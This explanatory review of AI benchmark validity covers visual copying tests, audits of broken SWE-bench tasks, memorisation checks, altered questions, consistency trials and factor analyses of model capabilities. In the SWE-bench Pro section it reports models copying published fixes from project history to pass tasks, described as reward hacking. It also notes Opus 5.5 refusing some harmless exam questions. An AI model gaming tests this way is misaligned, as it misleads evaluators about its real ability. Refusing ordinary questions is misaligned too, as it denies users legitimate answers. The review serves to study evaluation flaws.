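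The four models finished in the same order on the illustrations, and also on the 3D objects by a general measure of shape similarity. This suggests that skill at copying pictures is fairly consistent across quite different kinds of output. The comparison is small, but larger statistical studies of model scores include few visual tests.

The models rank quite differently on tests that depend less on sight. Opus 4.8 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. It also did better than GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on Vision2Web's full-stack sites, though it finished behind both on static pages. Image-to-code scores therefore provide information that ordinary coding tests miss, and Opus 4.8 seems to be weaker at seeing than at programming.

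Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by letting each model send questions about the pictures to a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model improved on every measure, and Opus 4.8 gained the most on the page layouts, rising to 0.43. With this help, GLM-5.2, which cannot take in images, reached 0.59 on half of the layouts, more than GPT-5.5 scored alone on the full set. Since a good image-to-code score can come from two models working together, it is evidence that one model can both interpret images and write code only if the wrapper doesn't interpret the images for it.

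### One element out of place

Most of these scores describe a whole page, and a model can get nearly everything right by following the page's general pattern. In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) tested what happens when one detail breaks the pattern. Such details are often deliberate, as when a shop makes one card in a list wider than the rest to draw attention to an offer.

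One experiment used 30 Design2Code pages with repeated elements, such as a stack of identical cards or a row of menu items. In each test, one card's width or one item's font size was changed to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of its normal value, and that number was blanked out in the page's code. The model saw the screenshot and the code, in which all the neighbouring elements were set to 100%, and had to fill in the blank with a multiple of ten. Copying the neighbours' value was always wrong, and the correct answer was visible only in the screenshot.

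Three positions, four sizes and two kinds of element gave 24 tests per page. The team ran each test once with a clean screenshot and once with small rectangles scattered over it, for 1,440 screenshots per model. The table shows the results for the clean screenshots.

| Model | Card width: correct | Card width: answered 100% | Font size: correct | Font size: answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 68.6% | 26.4% | 13.9% | 70.6% |
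| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.4% | 81.9% | 0.8% | 96.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 8.3% | 69.4% | 10.3% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 83.3% | 8.9% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 87.8% | 5.6% | 88.1% |
| Mean | 21.2% | 69.8% | 7.9% | 80.2% |

Codex raised the average for cards considerably, as the other four models were right only about 9% of the time. Larger changes were easier to spot. Average accuracy on cards was 35% when the altered card was 80% of the normal width and 12% when it was 110%.

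Sometimes a model detected the difference but did not use it in its answer. Sonnet 4.6 estimated one card's width at 118%, rounded that correctly to 120%, and then answered 100% to match the other cards. Only 15% of the 237 wrong answers that came with an explanation mentioned the difference, while 59% described the element as matching its neighbours and the rest referred only to the code. Most of these explanations came from Sonnet 4.6, so the proportions may not hold for other models. But they fit a wider tendency for models to make visual mistakes on questions that people find easy.

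Such a mistake would barely change a model's Design2Code scores. Suppose the original page shows a menu item 10% smaller than its normal font size, and the model uses the normal size. The item still pairs with its original, and block-match counts paired blocks in full even if their sizes differ. The wording and colour are right, the centre moves only slightly, and the CLIP comparison masks the text. A model could therefore score 95 on Design2Code and still get nearly every altered font size wrong.

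The experiment covers only two properties on 30 pages, and each model had one attempt, with no chance to display the result and compare it with the screenshot. A coding agent can do that, although Sun and colleagues found that their starting model viewed the finished page after its last edit in only about 11% of runs. The code in the prompt also showed 100% for every neighbouring element. A model that works from a screenshot alone has no such numbers to copy, so it may be less likely to follow the pattern.

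The tests date from March 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. Newer models may do better if they reason for longer. ChatGPT 5.3 answered more than half of the questions without reasoning, and 93% of those answers were "100%". When it reasoned at moderate length or more, the share of "100%" answers fell to about 40%, but only about 21% of its answers were correct. It detected a difference more often but usually got its size wrong.

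## Audits, altered questions and repeated trials

A model that always chooses the normal font size will be right about most menus, even if it ignores the screenshot. Similarly, an answer on an exam or coding test can be marked correct because the model memorized it, the question contained a clue or the grader checked too little. A failure can be just as misleading if the grader rejects good work. Researchers look for these faults by rereading the tests, changing the questions and asking the same question many times.

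### A review of 445 benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

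The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how its authors scored the answers and what they concluded. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
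| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The lack of statistics makes many comparisons between models hard to trust. If one model scores 82% on 200 questions and another scores 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points (assuming independent errors), so the two-point lead is very weak evidence that the first model is better.

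The review makes eight recommendations. Authors should define the ability they want to test, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any material they reuse. They should also check for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. The advice on reused material applies to exams written for people. For example, candidates sit the American AIME mathematics contest without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

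Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which are the source of some of the most widely quoted coding scores.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark that had already gone through one round of checks. The company selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

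The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation". The task description didn't mention that name, so a working solution that used a different one would fail.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the programmers had fixed three at once and their tests covered all three. Models often fixed the fault in the description and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

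The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. To reach 80.9%, the best score at the time, such a model would have to solve about 97% of the other tasks. But models passed some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, or 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82.

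The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 had trouble with. That choice also made the audit much better at finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. A task whose tests accept almost anything would probably have been among the 362 that o3 solved every time, which the audit left out.

### Solutions remembered from training

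A model can pass an otherwise impossible task if it has seen the answer. One Django task required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from Django's release notes, that the setting had been added around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out memorized material from each model. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix to Django's login code, and Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced parts of a task's description and the exact change when given only the task's identification number.

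Since GPT-5 had the solutions, it could have given them away in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this, and its staff also reviewed them. The examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores, because a model may have memorized a two-line fix that it could easily have written anyway.

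### How a model can pass a broken task

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro because it found less contamination there in its own checks. GPT-5 had the highest initial score, 23.3%, when most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs attributed the gap to Pro's harder and more realistic tasks.

OpenAI audited Pro in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken, a figure between the two results, and withdrew its recommendation because of it.

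The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The model with the best score, 80.3%, passed 587 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. If 219 tasks (30%) are broken, only 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It could have done so in several ways.

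Some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents found about 30. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, also found many weak tests. One task was supposed to let users of a discussion forum register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so a program that still required one would pass.

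The same audit found a task in which a correct program fails. The program had to check whether a value is missing from a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the program should return "true", but the test counted only "false" as correct. The benchmark's builders had copied the tests from a version of the project that still contained this mistake.

Models can also guess the names that a strict test requires. Programmers on the same project tend to name things in similar ways, so a model that reads the surrounding code may choose the name used in the hidden test. Inferring names this way takes real skill, but the test is supposed to measure a different one.

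A model may also know the published fix or be able to find it. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June after finding that some models had copied solutions from the project's history. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the coding-tool company Cursor blocked access to known fixes.

Even so, broken tasks can't explain all of the progress on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 had the best initial score, 23.3%, or 170 tasks, so it solved at most 33% of the 512 sound ones. Even if the later model passed every broken task, it also passed 368 sound ones, or 72%. The success rate on sound tasks therefore at least doubled in eight months. This calculation doesn't distinguish skill from memory, and it assumes that every task OpenAI didn't count as broken is sound.

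OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire a test on which Anthropic's best model was far ahead of its own, but people outside the company had found the same kinds of fault. When Artificial Analysis replaced the test in its coding index, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8, which had 73. Repairs to Terminal-Bench had barely changed the order of models, but a replacement test can differ from the original in difficulty and subject as well as in quality. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists neither SWE-bench Pro nor its first replacement.

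### Questions with something changed

Researchers can test for memorisation by changing a question in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands it. For example, a model that has memorised "the answer is b" will answer incorrectly if the correct option moves to d.

Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, with 1,171 multiple-choice questions in total and a pass mark of 65%. Only Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 passed all 30. The regular GPT-5 averaged 64.2% over three runs of the exam for testers in the gambling industry, about a third of a question short of a pass.

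The questions and answers are freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training. Ul Haq and Cabot took 87 questions that each of the two top models had answered correctly and changed them in six ways, which gave 515 altered questions per model. A certified tester checked the altered questions.

| Change | GPT-5: wrong answers | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 3 | 8 |
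| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options made irrelevant, with "none of the above" added | 12 | 8 |

GPT-5 got 93.6% of the altered questions right and Gemini got 91.5%. (Gemini's errors in the table add up to 43, one fewer than its total implies.) Neither model could have done this well by memorising answer letters or exact wording. They may still have learned the facts from the exam board's published material, as people who study for the exam do.

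The drop from 100% probably overstates the effect of the changes, because the study used only questions that the models had already answered correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky. Asking the original questions again would have shown how many errors appear without any change, but the study reports no such comparison.

Changing the answer options caused much larger drops in accuracy in an earlier medical study. Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the only correct answer to 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The six models tested, listed in PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*, included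 GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy fell by up to 38%.

A model that had learned to recognise the usual answer to a familiar case would struggle with the altered questions, because that answer is no longer on the list. But the change also makes the task harder, since the model must be sure every other option is wrong instead of just finding the best one. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, so a human comparison would help show how much of the drop comes from memorisation. All six models are also old by now. In a separate study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash missed roughly 14% and 9% of their "none of the above" questions, but those were about software testing, so comparing the two studies doesn't measure progress in medicine.

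Researchers can also remove information that a question is supposed to need. Gu (2025) took 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that require a picture and gave them to models without the picture. Most models still did better than the 20% expected from guessing. They may have remembered the questions or used clues in the text, such as a disease that often goes with the symptoms described. Removing the pictures from a second set of medical questions barely changed the scores, so those questions have the same weakness as the image questions in the Spanish medical exam.

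### Repeated trials on easy questions

A single correct answer may be luck even if the question is sound. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in 136 families of four, and collected six answers to each question. They used these answers to estimate how often four answers in a row would all be correct. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but only about 86% on whole families of questions.

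The calculation requires all k attempts to succeed, while the coding measure pass@k requires only one. If c of n answers are correct, the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n are all correct is C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model that gets five of six answers right scores 0.83 for a single try, but only C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 0.33, when four answers must all be correct. The score for the family is the product of the results for its four questions.

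| Model | Single try | Whole families | Families on maths and following rules | Families on vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

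Across all the models, roughly half of the lost family points came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking each question several times and taking a majority vote could help only with the second group.

When one of the top twelve models failed a family, it usually failed only one of the four versions, often the same one that other models failed. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong at least once, while the other three versions caused few errors. The models clearly had much of the necessary skill, but some detail in that version led most of them to a wrong answer.

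Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual errors were common partly because 58% of the questions include pictures, but the models also got those questions wrong about twice as often as text questions. Another language model sorted the errors into types, and a second one classified 72% as visual.

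More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the maths and rule-following tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the vision tasks. A model that has miscounted the mugs in a photo can't correct the count by reasoning from the wrong number. However, the models had no tools, and an agent that could crop and enlarge the photo might do better.

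In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what was different. These mistakes resemble the font-size errors in copied web pages. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses in models' perception.

Four people answered the original question in each family of Humanity's First Exam without calculators or other tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better on single tries. If people's errors were random, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all sixteen answers in a family right only about 21% of the time. The real figure may well be higher, because people probably repeat their mistakes on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on whole families, so their results don't show that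 models are less consistent than people.

The results show that models and people find different things difficult. On the larger set of questions from which the team chose the final exam, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths and rule-following (76%). Models showed the opposite order on the final exam. An employer might reasonably trust a human assistant who never makes arithmetic mistakes to count boxes in a photo, but that inference is much less safe for a model.

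The team chose questions that models had already failed, so these percentages don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. But 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the team finished collecting questions, which suggests that many weaknesses persist from one generation to the next.

### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

Scores rise when a model remembers or copies solutions, when weak tests accept incorrect solutions, and when a model can answer questions from clues. Scores fall when tests require details that the task doesn't state or when the answer key is wrong.

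All 60 models missed the same 15 software-testing questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. One question is about a typical input device for games, and the options are a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The keyed answer is the touch screen, but many players would choose the joystick. Ul Haq and Cabot acknowledge that such options could confuse people as well as models.

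A model can also lose marks for reasons largely unrelated to the skill being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* require answers in a structured format, so a model may fail because it formatted a correct answer wrongly. In Humanity's First Exam, Opus 5.5 refused to answer some harmless questions. Its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if those refusals counted as correct. A refusal is a failure for a user who needs an answer, but it isn't evidence that the model can't see or count.

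When judging a model's breadth, a score that is too high in one job doesn't offset a score that is too low in another. A model could meet the required standard in programming only because it remembered the fixes, and miss the standard in games testing only because the answer key was wrong. Its average score might be about right, but a user would misjudge its ability at both jobs.

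## Statistical studies of whether scores reflect one capability or many

Models that do well on one test generally do well on others, which is necessary if an average over many tests is to replace the separate scores. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks two at a time and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One passage of Epoch AI's write-up swaps these two figures.) A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

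Models may have a single underlying ability that helps with every task, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time. The difference affects what a model can do outside the tests, because a single ability would carry over to new tasks and separate ones might not.

### Components and factors

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one, so researchers look for a few dimensions that account for most of them. The simplest method is principal component analysis, which first rescales every test so that the models' scores have a variance of 1. It then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

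Suppose researchers give three tests to a group of models, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. If the scores on each test are standardized to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The first principal component weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, which is 80% of the total. If the correlations are only 0.2, its variance is 1.4, or 47% of the total. This 47% is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would account for a third of the total even if the tests were unrelated.

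The percentage also depends on the number of tests. For k tests with the same correlation r between every pair, it is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. A correlation of 0.2 gives 47% with three tests but 27% with twelve, so percentages from studies that use different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable.

Factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. Its basic equation is x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores, f is its level on each factor, L holds the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor) and e is the remainder, which includes luck and quirks of format. In the example with correlations of 0.7, a single factor with a loading of 0.84 on every test fits exactly, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. This factor accounts for 70% of the total variance and 100% of the variance the tests share. The same data can therefore give 70%, 80% or 100%, depending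 on the method and which variance is counted.

Researchers also need a rule for how many dimensions to keep. In parallel analysis, a common method, they generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, then keep only the dimensions that explain more of the variation in scores than the matching dimensions in the random data.

### Old and new models in one sample

A general factor can look strong simply because a sample covers several years of models. Suppose that among models of the same generation, scores on each of the three tests have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between any two tests is only 0.2. The next generation has the same spread and correlations, but its models average 26 points higher on every test. If a study pools equal numbers of models from both generations, the correlation between any two tests rises to about 0.7.

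If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from both generations, each model's expected score is 13 points above or below the overall average just because of its age. This adds 13², or 169, to the variance of each test, which rises from 100 to 269, and to the covariance of each pair of tests, which rises from 20 to 189. The correlation becomes 189/269, or 0.70, and the first component's share of the variance rises from 47% to 80%.

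The larger figure is correct for the pooled sample, and the newer models are better at everything. But that figure would mislead a buyer choosing between two current models, because within either generation, a high score on one test is only weak evidence of a high score on another.

Epoch AI warns that, in its own data, the range of models a benchmark covers can affect how closely its scores match those of other benchmarks. Its scores for METR's Time Horizons benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

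### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three colleagues concluded that models have three distinct abilities. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor instead. Two later studies examined how much of such a factor comes from differences in model size or age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adjusted for release date.

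| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis with no structure fixed in advance | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis based on a theory of human abilities | A general factor with about 66% of the variance, plus one narrower factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Factor analysis, with an adjustment for model size | Average correlation of 0.64 before the adjustment and 0.48 after |
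| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests in the main set | Principal component analysis, with an adjustment for release date | First component of 90% before the adjustment and 77% after |

Burnell's team called its three factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next words of a text) and reasoning. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so the result is closer to a single general factor than it would be if the three were independent. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, as one might expect with only 29 AI models. It scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

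The team found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. This is still good evidence for more than one ability, because a single number can't represent a change that raises one ability and lowers another.

Ilić and Gignac used a theory of human intelligence to group their tests of AI models under four abilities, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They found a general factor and one combined factor for specialist knowledge and reading, rather than the four separate abilities they had expected. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between cognitive tests in people.

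Ilić and Gignac took their sample from a public leaderboard with thousands of entries, many of them slightly altered copies of the same model. They removed models with similar names because copies would strengthen the correlations. They got much the same results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects an ability to solve unfamiliar problems or the kind of achievement that lets a student who has studied every subject hard do well in every exam.

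The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for keeping them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and, using a less strict rule than parallel analysis, kept eight factors that resemble separate skills. The number also depends on the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, since many of them appear to measure the same thing.

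### Adjusting for size

Kearns used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. He then calculated how much better or worse each model did than its size predicted, and correlated these differences between tasks.

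The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By his figures, the first component's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains a fair part of the general factor, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on many others.

Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In his own analysis, which includes size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But his analysis also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curves, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. When he transformed the scores without including size, the largest factor again accounted for 41%, so the transformation was responsible for nearly all of the drop.

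Model size explained only 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor, so the factor does not measure only size. A larger model may also do better on many tasks because it has learned more, in which case adjusting for size would remove some of the ability that researchers are trying to measure.

### Adjusting for release date

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had results on all five tests in his main set, which covers general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, Python programming and graduate-level science. He estimated how fast scores on each test were rising and subtracted that trend. This reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so models still strongly tended to be better or worse than their contemporaries on all five tests.

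Krakauer also argues that the general factor has started to weaken. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the next six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, but samples this small could easily produce such a difference by chance. Newer models also answer most questions correctly on the easier tests, so luck accounts for more of the remaining differences between them, which alone would weaken the correlations.

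Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. He suggests that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. However, only nine models had scores on all six tests in his comparison, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.69. The true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

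HumanEval is also close to saturated, and most models with MMLU-Pro scores are probably recent ones that solve nearly all of HumanEval's problems. In the larger sample, by contrast, HumanEval has almost the same weight in the first component as MMLU, the easier test that MMLU-Pro extends.

He also argues that, apart from the general factor, models gain one skill at the expense of another. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. Once a model's overall level is removed, a result above its own average on one test must be offset by results below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the correlations would average about −0.25 even if no skill came at the expense of another.

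The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairings may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and careful execution of routine steps, although parallel analysis did not support a second component in his study.

### A component that looks like Claude

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance, much less than in Krakauer's study. Epoch AI used more benchmarks, and more varied ones, including tests of video understanding and computer use, and had to fill gaps in the data with estimates. The benchmarks that dominate the component all have positive weights of similar size, so the component works much like an average.

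The second component separates tests of agents doing office work or operating a computer from tests of vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of public scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, some of them multimodal. Two dimensions were enough to predict missing scores, and adding more made the predictions worse. All 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first dimension. On the second, several Claude models were again near one end, along with coding and long-document benchmarks, while competition maths was at the other. The two studies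 share some data, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled some gaps from Epoch AI's collection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

The scores in this collection are also sparse, with 77% of the model-benchmark combinations missing. To check their result without estimating missing scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked at smaller blocks of complete data, where two components always accounted for more than 90% of the variance. But the block with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) states that n models can reveal at most n − 1 dimensions, so six models can reveal at most five, however many abilities they have.

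A component can reflect something other than an ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed 54 benchmarks for agents. Among eight models that used the same wrapper, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance. When the sample also included other wrappers, this fell to 67.1%, and a second component appeared that explained 10.1%, which the paper attributes to the wrapper. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken this second component for a skill of the models.

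### One shared ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a strong first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once.

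*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way to rate every model on a single scale, but warns that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Such a scale can work well whether scores reflect one capability or many, so its success doesn't show which is true.

Psychologists have had a similar argument since the early twentieth century. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a statistical pattern from its use as a cause, such as a faster or more efficient brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores could correlate because the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. For example, contract law, tax advice and coding tasks all require careful reading, so scores on them would correlate even if they had nothing else in common.

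Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became very good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if one ability improved everything. But they might buy this data because training on one industry also helps with others.

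In the Cohere experiments, training on code improved reasoning about ordinary text, but by much less than it improved programming, which suggests that the two abilities overlap only partly.

A better test would use a task unlike anything in the training data. In the deep world, the models with the best general scores should also do best on that task, while in the contingent world they might not. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, and benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample of unusual tasks.

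### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Leaderboards now list academic benchmarks alongside economic ones, which imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. If the economic scores reflected only general capability, a company could save effort by reading a single index. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether they do, using a copy of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026.

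The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The four economic benchmarks are GDPval (which uses tasks from paid occupations), Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two tests in which an agent uses tools to serve simulated customers. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and Zhu's main results are based on those. Zhu set out four hypotheses, with thresholds for passing, before looking at the data.

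The data clearly supported the first hypothesis, that a single factor dominates. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis retained only that component, because the second had a variance of 0.91, while second components from random data of the same size had variances of up to 1.57.

Release date accounted for about half of the differences between configurations on the dominant factor. To see how much of the factor depends on date, Zhu extracted three factors. Adjusting for release date reduced the largest factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points fell just short of the 15-point threshold, and Zhu reports the result as a failure.

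The drop is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. Like adjusting for model size, this adjustment removes some real progress, because later models have better data and training methods.

The economic benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had chosen. They grouped together only in the three-factor version, which parallel analysis did not support.

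Zhu then asked whether several factors predict economic scores better than one number does. The procedure hides one economic benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven. Each round also sets aside a fifth of the configurations, so every prediction is for a configuration that was not used to fit the method. One version predicts from a configuration's average score on the eleven benchmarks, and the other from its levels on three factors.

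The average explained 77.1% of the variation in economic scores, while the three factors explained 80.8% and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. This gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. The three factors fit scores on GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the banking test better than the average did, but the result for the fourth benchmark was inconclusive.

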